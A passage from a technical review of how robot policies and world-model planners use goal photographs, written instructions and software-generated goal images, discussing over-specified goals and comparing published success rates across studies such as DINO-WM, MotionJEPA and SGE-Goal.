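Measuring how much the extra demand harms the main task would require training new policies. One group of demonstrators would move both the mug and the book to match photographs like these, while another would move only the mug. Training one policy on each set of demonstrations would give both policies equal exposure to mismatched pictures. If the first policy placed the mug less reliably, having to move the book as well would be the likely cause. If both placed the mug well where an ordinary photograph policy failed, unfamiliarity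 with mismatched pictures would be the better explanation for that failure.

### Where photographs do better

The sketch study also shows why people use pictures. For the four skills that involve a loose object, the policy given written commands had a larger position error than the policy given photographs. Written commands worked better for the two drawer skills, where there is little to specify beyond open or closed, and for standing a can upright. Both picture policies tended to put the can in the right place without turning it upright.

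Sundaresan and colleagues tested vague language separately, in 15 scenarios such as moving an apple near an orange when there were several oranges. The policy given written commands retried excessively in 40% of these attempts, compared with 13% for the sketch policy, and its position error was nearly twice as large. But some of the commands, such as "complete the rainbow", were also unlike anything in its training, so unfamiliar input may explain part of the difference, as it may for photographs.

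In *Octo*, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained a single policy on 800,000 recordings from many robots to follow either a written instruction or a photograph of the goal. On tasks with a small arm called the WidowX, the policy's success rate was 25% higher with photographs than with words. The researchers suggest that pictures provide more information about how to do the task.

The sample was again small, with ten attempts at each of two tasks. According to the project page for *Octo*, the robot put a carrot on a plate or an eggplant in a pot in 50% of attempts when instructed in words. The 25% gap is probably in percentage points, because a quarter more than ten successes would be 12.5. If there were also 20 trials with photographs, the comparison was 15 successes against 10, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 19% of the time. In another set of trials with the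 same written tasks, a smaller version of the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, so the two sets of trials with words differed by more than words and photographs did.

The policy was also trained more on photographs, because only 56% of the data had written instructions and it always used goal images for the rest. Ghosh and colleagues mention this shortage of written instructions as the likely reason for the large difference between the two formats. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether pictures are better instructions or the policy was just trained more on them.

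*π0.7* (2026), the most recent comparison, adds computer-generated pictures of the near future to written commands. The pictures helped the robot follow unusual requests, such as picking up the fruit on the largest plate. They were critical when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because its training had covered only the opposite direction. They made little difference for short new tasks, such as scooping rice or spinning a desk fan. The software bases each picture on the robot's current view, so the picture's lighting and background should mostly match the scene. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a photograph from another day would work.

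The pictures in *π0.7* also include the robot's arm because they can show how the gripper should grasp the fridge handle, which a command to open the door doesn't explain. The arm's pose would be incidental in a photograph of the mug on the coaster.

### When the starting picture matters too

In an earlier study, *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022), Cui, Niekum and colleagues used networks trained on general images to score how well recorded robot images satisfied a goal. In a simulated kitchen, images from the same scene worked better as goals than internet photographs or hand drawings. The researchers expected this because an image from the same scene looks more like the robot's own view.

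This doesn't contradict the sketch study, because Cui and colleagues never trained a policy on drawings. They used ready-made encoders that had not been trained to match a drawing to a robot's camera image. Their tasks also involved visible changes, such as opening a microwave. They note that their method doesn't suit goals defined by position, so they could not use it to test whether a mug ended up on a coaster.

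Their most useful idea for over-specified goals was to compare changes instead of finished scenes. The user supplies a picture from before the task, $G_0$, as well as the goal picture, $G_f$. If $X_0$ is the robot's first camera image, $X_t$ is its current one and $\psi$ is the encoder, the score is

$$\cos\big(\psi(X_t)-\psi(X_0),\ \psi(G_f)-\psi(G_0)\big).$$

This measure is highest when the robot's scene has changed in the same direction as the scene in the user's two pictures. With image goals, it worked better than comparing the finished scenes directly.

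Suppose, as before, that an embedding is the sum of one part for the objects and one for the light. If the lamp is on in both of the woman's pictures and off in both of the robot's, the light part cancels out within each pair, so the robot no longer needs to match lighting it can't control. But if her sleeve moves the book between her two pictures, that movement is part of the change, and the score still rewards the robot for moving the book.

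### When a photograph leaves out the task

Sometimes a photograph contains too little information. Liu and colleagues had a robot put a bitter melon on either the middle or the bottom layer of a locker. The melon was out of view on either layer, so the goal photograph couldn't show which one the person wanted. A policy given only written instructions succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts. The researchers gave no score for their photograph policy because it couldn't reliably choose the right layer.

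Such a photograph can still be over-specified in other ways. It shows the background and the positions of nearby objects, but not which layer to use, the one fact that defines the task. Masking the background would remove unwanted requirements but would not identify the layer.

Photographs and words did equally well in three other sets of real tasks, which involved test tubes and toy fruit and had no door to hide the result. The policy given only photographs and the policy given only words each succeeded in 26 of 120 attempts. Giving the policy both formats raised this to 33, and also training the network to predict features of the goal image as well as the robot's actions raised it to 39.

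In simulation, the benefit of each format depended on the task. The researchers ran 50 trials of each task. On 40 tasks with coloured blocks, the policy succeeded 71% of the time with words and 39% with photographs, partly because picking up a block and transferring it could leave identical final views, an ambiguity that words resolved. With blocks in new colours, the policy given words never succeeded, while the one given photographs succeeded 45% of the time. Giving the policy both formats reduced this to 11%, and the additional training objective raised it to 66%.

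### Training on pictures, giving orders in words

Myers and colleagues developed a compromise called GRIF, in which a robot learns mostly from pictures but takes its instructions in words. One encoder, $h$, describes the change from the starting image $s_0$ to the goal image $g$. Another, $f$, describes a written instruction $\ell$. The researchers train the encoders to give similar embeddings to a change and an instruction for the same task. They measure the similarity with

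$$C(s_0,g,\ell) = \cos\big(f(\ell),\,h(s_0,g)\big).$$

For each labelled demonstration, training raises the similarity between the instruction and the correct pair of images, relative to incorrect pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{C(s_0,g,\ell)/\tau}}{e^{C(s_0,g,\ell)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{C(s_i,g_i,\ell)/\tau}}.$$

The sum covers the incorrect pairs, and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them from the correct one. A second loss does the same with incorrect instructions. The policy then learns to act on the shared embedding. It can train on pairs of images from recordings that have no instructions, and a person can later control it with words.

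In principle, this removes incidental detail. An instruction to put the mug on the coaster doesn't mention the book, so the image embedding can match the instruction more closely if it leaves the book out. But the incorrect pairs need careful selection, because if they mostly come from other scenes, the encoders can find the right pair by recognising the objects, without learning what changed. The researchers therefore took half of each training batch from neighbouring recordings, which often showed the same scene.

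GRIF was tested on a real arm with 15 new instructions in three toy-kitchen scenes, with 5 or 10 attempts at each instruction. It clearly outperformed all four alternatives on 8 of the instructions and was similar to the best of them on the rest. A version whose image encoder received only the goal image, without the starting image, failed almost completely. This supports matching instructions to the change between the two images rather than to the goal image alone. It doesn't measure the harm from incidental detail, because a single goal image may also leave it unclear which object moved.

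The scoring did penalise one kind of unrequested rearrangement. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot moved the wrong object while trying to grasp it, even if the robot later completed the task. The position requirements were much looser. An object that belonged in front of a microwave only had to be in the correct quarter of the scene and roughly in line with the microwave. Little in GRIF's training pushes its embedding to preserve more exact positions, because the training instructions seldom give distances.

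## Tests of planners that compare predicted scenes with a goal image

Researchers can't tell from a policy's success rate why it picked up the wrong can. Planners are easier to diagnose because researchers can check the world model's predictions separately from how the planner scored them against the goal image. In 2026, several groups tested planners with unfamiliar backgrounds, moving objects and poor light. Most apparently changed the goal image in the same way as the scene, so their tests didn't measure over-specification.

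### How the planners choose an action

Most of the tests involve DINO-WM or a closely related model. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (*DINO-WM*, 2024) built the model on DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder that they left unchanged. In the configuration that later studies tested, the encoder divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Zhou and colleagues trained a world model on recorded movements to predict these numbers for the next image from the most recent images and the robot's actions. The recordings needed no rewards or task labels.

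The planner then runs the search cycle described earlier, drawing action sequences and favouring those that end nearest the goal. For each sequence, the world model predicts the next embedding and repeats this from each new prediction until it reaches the final embedding $\hat z_T$. The sequence's score is $\lVert \hat z_T - z_g\rVert^2$, a sum of 75,264 squared differences, where $z_g$ is the goal image's embedding.

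V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-control version of *V-JEPA 2*, follows the same cycle. Its world model learned from less than 62 hours of unlabelled video of a robot arm, and the system then controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in the video. It represents each of an image's 256 patches with 1,408 numbers, and compares the predicted scene with the goal image by adding up the absolute differences between these numbers instead of the squared differences.

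Incidental detail affects the score because both sums cover the whole picture. Absolute differences give more relative weight than squared differences do to faint changes spread over a large area. In a hypothetical example, a misplaced mug changes every number in 8 patches by 3 units, while a misplaced book changes every number in 30 patches by 1 unit. With squared differences, the mug contributes $8 \times 3^2 = 72$ for each number that describes a patch, and the book contributes 30. With absolute differences, the mug contributes 24 and the book still contributes 30. A planner with time for one push would move the mug under the first score and the book under the second.

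Giving some patches a weight of zero would not fully solve the problem, because encoders of this type pass information between patches. A lamp can therefore also change the numbers for the patch that shows the mug.

The goal images for V-JEPA 2-AC include the robot's arm, whose pose is partly a deliberate instruction. To move an object, the planner receives three pictures: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the finished scene. It plans toward them in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 steps. Because it switches after a fixed number of steps, a difference between the scene and the first picture, such as an unlit lamp, could not keep it stuck on that picture.

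### Shared changes and mismatches

Suppose someone repaints the wall behind the desk. If the woman photographed her goal before the repainting, the goal is over-specified, because the image shows a wall colour that the robot cannot restore. If she photographed it afterwards, the wall already matches the goal image, but the robot may still fail because its encoder and world model may handle the unfamiliar colour badly.

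Write $z_T$ for the embedding that the camera would really produce at the end of a plan. The difference that the planner scores is then

$$\hat z_T - z_g = (\hat z_T - z_T) + (z_T - z_g).$$

The first bracket is the prediction error, and the second is the true difference between the outcome and the goal image, including any mismatch in the wall. When both images show the new wall, its effect largely cancels out of the second bracket, but it can still make the predictions worse. It can also make the encoding worse in a way that neither bracket measures. If the encoder barely detects a mug against the new colour, $z_T$ and $z_g$ both lack the mug, and a plan that leaves it off the coaster can get an excellent score.

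A detail in the goal image tests over-specification only if it differs from the scene, because the robot doesn't have to do anything about a detail that already matches. A constantly moving object usually causes a mismatch even if it appears in both, because it is rarely in the same place.

### Backgrounds that the goal image shares

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, tested DINO-WM on two simulated tasks. In PointMaze, a ball has to reach a target position in a maze. In Push-T, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block to a target position and then reach its own target position. The researchers changed the background only at test time, or added coloured dots that drifted through the picture without touching anything. They don't state whether the goal image also had the new background, but one illustration marks the start and the goal on the same background, which suggests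 that it did.

Converted from the published percentages, the numbers of successes in 50 attempts were:

| Test condition | PointMaze: DINO-WM | PointMaze: DINO-WM trained on varied backgrounds | PointMaze: JEPA-Bisim | Push-T: DINO-WM | Push-T: JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original background | 40 | 41 | 39 | 24 | 18 |
| Slight change | 36 | 41 | 40 | 19 | 18 |
| Colour gradient | 30 | 41 | 38 | 19 | 18 |
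| Large colour change | 28 | 34 | 43 | 7 | 16 |
| Large colour gradient | 24 | 32 | 39 | 12 | 16 |
| Moving dots | 39 | 41 | 41 | 6 | 15 |

On Push-T, DINO-WM lost an average of 47.6% of its successes across the five altered conditions, while the modified planner lost 7.8%. These percentages exaggerate the modified planner's advantage because it succeeded less often than DINO-WM before the changes. In the altered conditions, it averaged 16.6 successes, compared with 12.6 for DINO-WM. Both planners were trained on only 1,000 samples, a deliberately small number.

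To train a version of DINO-WM on varied backgrounds, Toso and colleagues recoloured the background in 40% of its training recordings. They kept the same frozen encoder and the same distance to the goal, so only the world model could improve. The drop in performance disappeared for the slight change and the ordinary gradient, and shrank for the two larger changes. Much of DINO-WM's trouble in PointMaze therefore seems to have come from poor predictions on unfamiliar backgrounds rather than from unnecessary detail in the goal image.

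JEPA-Bisim adds a second encoder, which reduces the description of each patch from 384 numbers to 32. Its training uses bisimulation, the principle that two scenes are equivalent if they develop in the same way. Let $w$ and $w'$ be the shorter embeddings of two recorded scenes, and let $\hat w_+$ and $\hat w'_+$ be the world model's predictions for one step later. Training reduces

$$\big(\lVert w-w'\rVert - \gamma\,\lVert \hat w_+-\hat w'_+\rVert\big)^2,$$

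where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If two scenes differ only in something that stays the same, such as the colour of a wall, they are as far apart one step later as they are now. The two terms can then be equal only if the distance is zero, so training tends to remove the wall's colour from the embedding.

The same pressure would remove a mug that nobody touches from the embedding, and in the extreme case every scene would have the same embedding. To prevent this, Toso and colleagues penalise embeddings that vary too little. They exempt the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because in their PointMaze images it mainly reflects the background and the layout. On a cluttered desk, that direction might reflect something the robot needs. Like the control-based methods described earlier, bisimulation also does not train the encoder to discard a book that the robot can push.

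*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on four simulated tasks with wood-grain backgrounds. Each recording had its own piece of grain that stayed fixed throughout, so a goal image from the same recording would share it. The planners had also trained on wood grain, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain their failures. LeWM, a planner that learns its own encoder and describes a whole image with 192 numbers, succeeded in only 20.4% of attempts on average and 4.0% on Push-T. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that LeWM succeeded in 81.3% of attempts in separate tests with the original Push-T background.

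The main fault here was in the encoder. LeWM trains its encoder to produce embeddings that the world model can predict, and a background that never changes is very easy to predict. The encoder can therefore fill its 192 numbers with the background and leave out the moving objects. Karmann and colleagues showed this in a simulated game of Pong by training a separate network to recover the state of the game from LeWM's embeddings. That network recovered the score almost perfectly but did no better on the ball than guessing the average every time. On Push-T with wood grain, the same kind of test located the pusher with an average error of 121 units, compared with 9 for their own method.

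MotionJEPA subtracts each training image from the next one, which cancels out the fixed background and leaves only the changes. An additional network, needed only during training, must predict a summary of these changes from the embeddings of the two images. It can do this only if the embeddings record the things that move. Goal-Aware Prediction also used subtraction, but it compared future images with the goal.

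MotionJEPA raised the average success rate to 81.8%. Another remedy trains a network to work out the robot's action from two successive embeddings. It reached 77.2% alone and 86.4% when combined with MotionJEPA. MotionJEPA's embeddings still contained the rough appearance of the background, so the planner didn't need to ignore the wood grain to succeed. This is what one would expect if the grain matched the goal image. When the researchers removed the part of training that preserves fixed features, the average fell to 65.4%.

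### Objects that keep moving

In the tests by Toso and colleagues, the drifting dots reduced DINO-WM's successes much more in Push-T than in PointMaze. It lost 18 of its 24 successes (75%) in Push-T, but only one (2.5%) in PointMaze. The tasks differed in difficulty and in the amount of training data, so the comparison doesn't establish why the dots mattered so much more in Push-T.

Shen and colleagues used a harder kind of distractor. They pasted up to eight moving objects into the images, such as extra balls or T-shaped blocks, that looked like the target except for their colour. These objects followed paths taken from other recordings, so the robot could see them but not push them. In the sample episodes, the goal image contains the same kind of clutter as the scene. Because the objects keep moving, they are probably in different places in the two images. If so, the goal image shows an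 arrangement that the robot cannot bring about.

The researchers trained each planner both without look-alikes and with the same number as in the test. The success rates were:

| Task | Planner | No look-alikes | Eight look-alikes, none in training | Eight look-alikes, eight in training | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball moving between two rooms | LeWM | 100% | 50% | 41% | 30% |
| | DINOv2-WM | 98% | 41% | 53% | |
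| | ConfigWM | 97% | 97% | 94% | |
| Push-T | LeWM | 81% | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| | DINOv2-WM | 59% | 2% | 4% | |
| | ConfigWM | 49% | 37% | 36% | |
| Arm moving a cube | LeWM | 81% | 45% | 53% | 53% |
| | DINOv2-WM | 81% | 57% | 53% | |
| | ConfigWM | 83% | 69% | 68% | |

DINOv2-WM uses the same image encoder as DINO-WM but condenses the patches into 192 numbers, so its results may not apply to DINO-WM. ConfigWM is the researchers' own planner.

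Training on the clutter didn't reliably restore performance. With one look-alike present, it raised DINOv2-WM's success rate from 47% to 93% in the two-room task but lowered LeWM's from 22% to 4% in Push-T. The drop may have occurred because a recording with several similar moving blocks doesn't show which one the user cares about.

The cube results are harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues added distractors by placing separate scenes side by side in a grid, which shrank the relevant scene to a quarter of the picture, or to a ninth with four or more distractors. Some of the decline may be due to this shrinking. Random actions also succeeded more than half the time on this task.

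ConfigWM uses a short description of the relevant object, such as "gray T block", much like a goal mask. Its encoder takes this phrase and a cluttered image, and learns to predict the embedding of a clean image that contains only the named object and the necessary surroundings. The planner encodes the current image and the goal image with the same phrase, which removes most traces of the look-alikes from both before it compares them.

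The encoder needed 57 million pairs of images and clean targets across the three tasks, including examples with every number of distractors. So even in the column labelled "none in training", only the later parts of ConfigWM had trained without distractors. The other planners had neither the phrase nor clean targets to learn from.

In a further test, the researchers kept the scene, goal image and planner the same but changed the phrase to name one of the other objects instead of the target. The average success rate fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% for random actions. The same goal image can therefore define different tasks, depending on which part of it the user names.

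It is less clear how much of the other planners' failure came from mismatched positions in the goal image. The researchers also measured how well they could estimate the relevant objects' positions and angles from the embeddings. As the number of look-alikes rose from zero to eight, the correlation between estimated and true values fell by about 0.5 on average for the other planners, but by only 0.005 for ConfigWM. With so little information about the target in their embeddings, the other planners would have done poorly even if every look-alike had matched the goal image exactly.

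### A dark scene and a bright goal image

One study, *Beyond Task Success* (Lee and Zhang, 2026), did create a clear mismatch by disturbing the robot's camera images but leaving the goal image clean. In one condition, Lee and Zhang cut the camera images to a fifth of their original brightness. They tested DINO-WM on 50 tasks in which a simulated arm had to move a drawer.

The success rate fell from 60% with clean images to 52% with dark ones and 50% with overexposed ones. With 50 tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The rate was 66% when the camera images arrived ten steps late, which is probably also due to chance, since a delay is unlikely to help.

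Combining the conditions gives somewhat better evidence of harm. Lee and Zhang used five visual disturbances, including blur and simulated water drops. On the tasks that DINO-WM had solved with clean images, it failed in 32 of 150 attempts with disturbed images. Delayed or missing images caused only 4 failures in 150 attempts, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't account for the 32. On the tasks it had failed with clean images, it succeeded in 15 of 100 attempts with disturbed images. The net loss was therefore 17 successes in 250 attempts, or about 7 percentage points.

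The researchers also tracked the effect of darkness through each stage of planning. At first, the darkness shifted the embedding 1.4 times as much as one ordinary step of the task did. They then ran the world model from the dark image and the clean one, using the same actions. By the fifth predicted step, only about 5% of the original difference remained. The world model had mostly restored the normal lighting, probably because its training recordings had no dark scenes.

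This matters because the planner compares the goal image with the prediction, not with the current view, and most of the mismatch had disappeared before that comparison. When the researchers scored the same 300 candidate plans from the clean image and from the dark one, the same plan usually ranked first both times. The conclusion of the earlier argument about the lamp was similar, but the reason there was that a constant mismatch adds the same amount to every plan's cost.

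The result depends on the planner and the task. On a cube-moving task, DINO-WM retained 23% of the difference by the fifth step, and in the dark it solved 8 of the 17 tasks it had solved with clean images. LeWM retained 85% of the difference and solved 2 of 15. For LeWM, the plan that ranked first with the clean image typically fell to 93rd out of 300.

These losses are not all due to over-specification. A dark image is also unfamiliar and may hide the cube, so the planner could do badly even with an equally dark goal image. Testing all four combinations of camera image and goal image would separate the effects. Write $S$ for the success rate, with the brightness of the camera image first and that of the goal image second. The cost of the mismatch is then

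$$M = \frac{S(\text{bright},\text{bright})+S(\text{dark},\text{dark})}{2} - \frac{S(\text{dark},\text{bright})+S(\text{bright},\text{dark})}{2}.$$

Each fraction contains one dark camera image and one dark goal image, so any harm that darkness does on its own appears in both and cancels out, provided the two kinds of harm are additive. Lee and Zhang measured only $S(\text{bright},\text{bright})$ and $S(\text{dark},\text{bright})$. They also used the simulator to determine when a task was complete, so their experiment doesn't test whether a planner in the dark could recognise that it had finished.

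The robot couldn't move or change the dots, the look-alikes, the backgrounds or the light. These tests therefore can't show whether a planner would push a book out of line to match a goal image, which is the clearest prediction from the earlier arithmetic.

### Separating prediction from comparison

Unfamiliar objects can make a planner fail even when it uses no goal image. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a real robot arm had to move a toy green pepper from a cutting board to a pan. An imitation policy proposed several plans, and the world model DINO-WM predicted their results as images. A general-purpose vision-language model then chose a plan by comparing the predictions with written instructions. The researchers added objects absent from DINO-WM's training, such as a kettle, a parcel and a pressure cooker.

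The new objects warped or vanished in the predicted images, and the predictions for familiar objects also got worse. In one case the world model predicted that a grasp would succeed when it failed, and in another the pepper disappeared. To measure the effect on the rest of the scene, Chen and colleagues erased the new objects from both the predictions and the true outcomes and compared what remained. DINO-WM scored 0.63 on a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical.

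Their remedy, ReOI, works while the robot is in use and requires no retraining of the world model:

1. The world model predicts the result of an ordinary movement, and a model that can interpret images looks for objects that distort or disappear in the prediction.
2. Image-editing software erases those objects from the current camera image and fills in the gaps.
3. The world model makes its predictions again from the edited image.
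4. The software pastes the missing objects back into the predicted images at the right depth, so that the system can reject plans in which the arm would hit them.

The similarity score for the familiar parts of the scene rose to 0.79. With the remedy, the robot completed the task safely in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 without it, and collisions fell from 4 to 1. If the remedy had no effect, a difference in success at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A more cautious method, which rejected any prediction too far from the training data, never completed the task.

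ReOI might also help a planner that uses a goal photograph taken before the kettle arrived. Erasing the kettle from the current image would make the image more familiar to the world model and also make it match the photograph, so if planning improved, it would be unclear which change had helped. ReOI would also do nothing about a book that appears in different places in the two images, because the world model may predict a familiar book well.

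Mylonas and Spyropoulos studied the opposite problem, a poor comparison with the goal. To rule out prediction errors, they placed a simulated ball at every permitted position, used the simulator to draw the image the camera would see, and compared each image's embedding with that of the goal image. For pairs of positions on the far side of a wall from the goal, the ordinary distance between embeddings was smaller for the position with the shorter route only 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. A planner would therefore have received misleading scores there even with a perfect world model.

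Their remedy passes the patch embeddings through a small network $A$ before calculating the distance. In the earlier notation, with $x_p$ for the predicted description of patch $p$ and $y_p$ for the goal's, the new cost is the average over all patches and numbers of

$$\big(A(x_p)-A(y_p)\big)^2.$$

The network learns from the order of events in successful attempts. If the robot saw image $e$ early in an attempt and image $l$ later, then $l$ should usually be closer to the goal. Training therefore reduces

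$$\max\{0,\ m + c(l) - c(e)\},$$

where $c$ is the new cost of an image and $m$ is the margin by which the later image should be cheaper. The researchers began with starting positions near the goal, where the ordinary distance works well, and gradually moved them further away. They also learned from failed attempts, by ranking images higher if they resembled those on successful routes.

Only the comparison changed, so any improvement must have come from it. Besides the gain in the two-room maze discussed earlier, the planner succeeded in 48 of 50 cases in a U-shaped maze, up from 41. In two-room mazes with the wall and doorway in new places, the new comparison correctly ranked positions on the far side of the wall 77.1% of the time.

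The remedy still includes every patch in the comparison, and the mazes used to test it contained no distractors. But in principle, the same training could teach a planner to ignore the book. If the book moved at random during successful attempts, later images would reliably score as closer to the goal than earlier ones only if the book's position had very little weight. Whoever decided which attempts were successful would then be supplying the information that the photograph lacks.

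## Goal images made by software

A goal photograph often doesn't match the scene because someone took it at another time. Software can avoid this by making the goal image from the robot's current camera view. For example, a woman at a desk types "Put the mug on the coaster", and an image editor redraws the view with the mug on the coaster. The book is straight and the lamp is off in the new image because they are that way on the desk.

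In the earlier worked example, a perfect edit would leave only the mug out of place, so the difference would be $(20, 0, 0)$. The planner would then push the mug first without anyone writing a goal mask, because the typed sentence replaces the mask.

### From an instruction to a movement

Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, built an early system of this kind, called SuSIE. They took an editor that follows written instructions and trained it further on videos of robots and people handling objects, until it could draw what the camera should see a short time later. They also trained a goal-conditioned policy to reach nearby later frames of robot recordings. The two parts work together like this:

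1. The editor takes the current camera image and the instruction, and draws a subgoal, which is a picture of the scene a little further into the task.
2. The policy takes the camera image and the subgoal, and moves the arm for a fixed number of steps.
3. The editor draws a new subgoal from the latest camera image, and the cycle repeats until time runs out.

The image editor in *π0.7* makes new goal images every four seconds, or sooner if the robot moves on to another part of the task. If a cloud dims the room, the next image shows the dimmer light. But if the arm knocks a book out of place, the next image will probably show the book where it landed, so the goal will no longer include putting it back.

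### When the editor changes something else

The editor might redraw the book a little to one side. If $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are its errors for the mug, the book and the lamp, the goal differs from the desk by $(20+e_1,\ e_2,\ e_3)$. If $e_2$ is small, the planner still starts with the mug but may nudge the book afterwards, while a large $e_2$ makes it start with the book again. If the editor adds an object, such as a second mug, the robot can't reach the goal because it can't create that object.

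Such errors still occur with recent editors. *VerifLM* (Chen, Chen and Chou, 2026), which used Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, illustrates four common faults: an editor may shift the camera's viewpoint, distort an object, move one that should stay still, or draw two objects touching in a way that looks plausible but is physically impossible. *IM-ENGINE* (2026) attributes most of its failures to make goal images to the editing stage, which sometimes alters the object that the moved one should sit on or beside.

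One precaution is to give the image editor careful instructions. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) prompts it to keep the exact number of objects, erase moved objects from their old places and leave the framing unchanged. Coloured boxes mark what may move, and in some versions an outline proposed by a person shows where the object should end up.

### Choosing among pictures and tolerating their flaws

*GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) deals separately with two faults in generated goal images. Some images show the wrong task, while others show the right task with odd colours, blurring or misshapen objects.

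The researchers added a filter to address the first fault. The editor draws four to eight candidate goal images, a classifier estimates how likely each is to represent progress on the instruction, and the policy receives only the highest-ranked one. To train the classifier, the researchers used successful recordings as good examples and made bad ones by swapping in the wrong instruction or goal image, or by reversing the order of the two images.

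The classifier that filters the candidate images can determine which task the robot attempts. When the instruction was to put a piece of toy sushi into a bowl, seven of the eight candidates showed it going into a drawer, and the classifier picked the eighth. But when the instruction was to put a banana into the drawer, the classifier chose an image of the banana going into the bowl. The robot followed that image until the next set of candidates led it back to the drawer. The researchers suspect that the training recordings contain too many objects going into bowls.

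None of the bad training examples combines correct progress with one unwanted change, so training does little to teach the classifier to reject a picture in which the sushi is in the bowl but a nearby cup has also moved.

To remedy the second fault, Hatch and colleagues varied the current image and the goal image separately during training. Researchers routinely vary the cropping, brightness and colours of training images at random, but they usually apply the same variation to both. With separate variation, the policy regularly sees a bright scene with a dim goal, or the reverse, while the correct action stays the same. Ordinary demonstrations lack these combinations, which caused the difficulty with the lamp in imitation learning. The method should in principle also help with photographs taken on another day. It can't teach a policy to ignore a displaced book, because it never moves an object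 independently of the rest of the picture.

They tested both changes on CALVIN, a simulated desk where a robot has to complete up to five tasks in a row. The table gives the average number completed:

| Version | SuSIE | UniPi |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.94 | 1.02 |
| With the filter | 2.96 | 1.36 |
| With separate image variation | 3.51 | 1.10 |
| With both | 3.69 | 1.56 |

UniPi generates a short video and infers the actions that connect its frames. Its controller compares two generated frames, which tend to have the same flaws, and this may be why varying the two images separately helped it so little. SuSIE's policy compares a real camera image with a generated one. Separate variation helped it a lot, with the same image editor and no filter, so much of its trouble must have come from the policy's sensitivity to how the images looked.

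The combined method raised SuSIE's total from 65 to 84 successes in 120 attempts with a real robot arm at cluttered tables. Luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time, although nearly half the extra successes came from one of the four tasks.

### Telling the editor where to edit

*Goal Images Are Control Targets*, from October 2026, tries to prevent unwanted changes with a method called SGE-Goal. It splits the edit into three steps:

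1. Object detectors find the object named in the instruction and mark its pixels in the camera image.
2. An image model predicts which pixels the object will cover after the task.
3. A second image model draws the goal, using the camera image, the instruction and both sets of marked pixels.

During training, the second model incurs a penalty for changing anything outside the marked regions. If $I$ is the original image, $\hat I$ the edited one, $N$ the number of values in an image and $M$ a mask equal to 1 in either region, the penalty is

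$$\frac{1}{N}\,\big\lVert(\hat I-I)\odot(1-M)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two images point by point. This discourages changes elsewhere, but the finished model still draws the whole picture and can make them.

The researchers judged each editor by the success of policies that used its images. They kept the policies fixed and changed only the source of the goal image. The first four columns show results for three policies on CALVIN, and the last shows results on SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulator modelled on a real robot set-up.

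| Source of goal image | GR-MG, one task | GR-MG, five tasks | GHIL-Glue, one task | Adapted Octo, one task | SIMPLER-Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real final frame | 73.6% | – | 39.0% | 36.2% | – |
| SGE-Goal, built on FLUX.1 Kontext | 73.1% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 34.7% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% | 13.2% | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 60.2% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 21.0% | 2.1% |
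| SuSIE's editor | 55.8% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, unmodified | 50.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 19.7% | 2.1% |

SGE-Goal had an advantage on CALVIN because it had trained on about 22,000 examples from that benchmark, while the commercial editors were general-purpose products. But this training alone doesn't explain its lead. When the researchers trained the same FLUX editor without the masks, success with GR-MG was 50.7%, almost the same as with the unmodified editor. On SIMPLER-Bridge, Gemini led by 12 successes to 8 in 96 attempts, which is too close to rank the two.

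In the five-task tests, each edited picture became the starting point for the next edit, so mistakes could accumulate. If every task succeeded independently at the one-task rate, the robot would complete about 10% of five-task sequences with Gemini's pictures and about 21% with SGE-Goal's. The actual rate was less than half the estimate for Gemini and higher than the estimate for SGE-Goal. A system that starts each edit from a fresh camera image, as in *π0.7*, would not carry mistakes forward in the same way.

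### How much the unwanted changes matter

*Goal Images Are Control Targets* also tests whether unwanted changes predict failure. An automatic evaluator scored the pictures on 15 points, and the researchers correlated each editor's scores with the success of the policies. The table gives the strength of each correlation, from 0 to 1, without its direction:

| What the evaluator scored | Three CALVIN policies | SIMPLER-Bridge |
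|---|---|---|
| Changing the correct object | 0.87–0.95 | 0.85 |
| Moving objects nobody mentioned | 0.23–0.57 | 0.17 |
| Inventing objects | 0.05–0.25 | 0.29 |
| Changing colours unnecessarily | 0.65–0.87 | 0.59 |
| Photographic realism | 0.07–0.25 | 0.02 |

With only nine sources of pictures, a correlation must reach about 0.7 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper argues that policies need pictures free of spurious changes, but its results for moved and invented objects give that claim little support, and choosing the wrong object seems to matter far more.

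The comparison may also hide the harm done by unwanted changes to the goal image. An editor that hardly alters the picture will seldom move nearby objects, but its goal images are useless because they still show the mug in its old place. The paper acknowledges that SGE-Goal can disturb nearby objects more than an editor that changes little. A fairer test would be to add a single unwanted change to a good goal image and see whether the robot acts on it.

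SGE-Goal makes such mistakes too. It drew a magenta block in a drawer where a blue block had been, and in another scene it selected a yellow pepper because its target, a yellow duck, was hidden in a box.

A written instruction can make a policy less sensitive to a bad goal image. When the adapted Octo policy received only goal images, its success rate varied by 20 percentage points depending on the image editor used. When it also received the instruction, its success rate was between 45.3% and 49.3% for every editor. The policy had trained on goal images and instructions separately, and could solve most of these tasks from the instruction alone.

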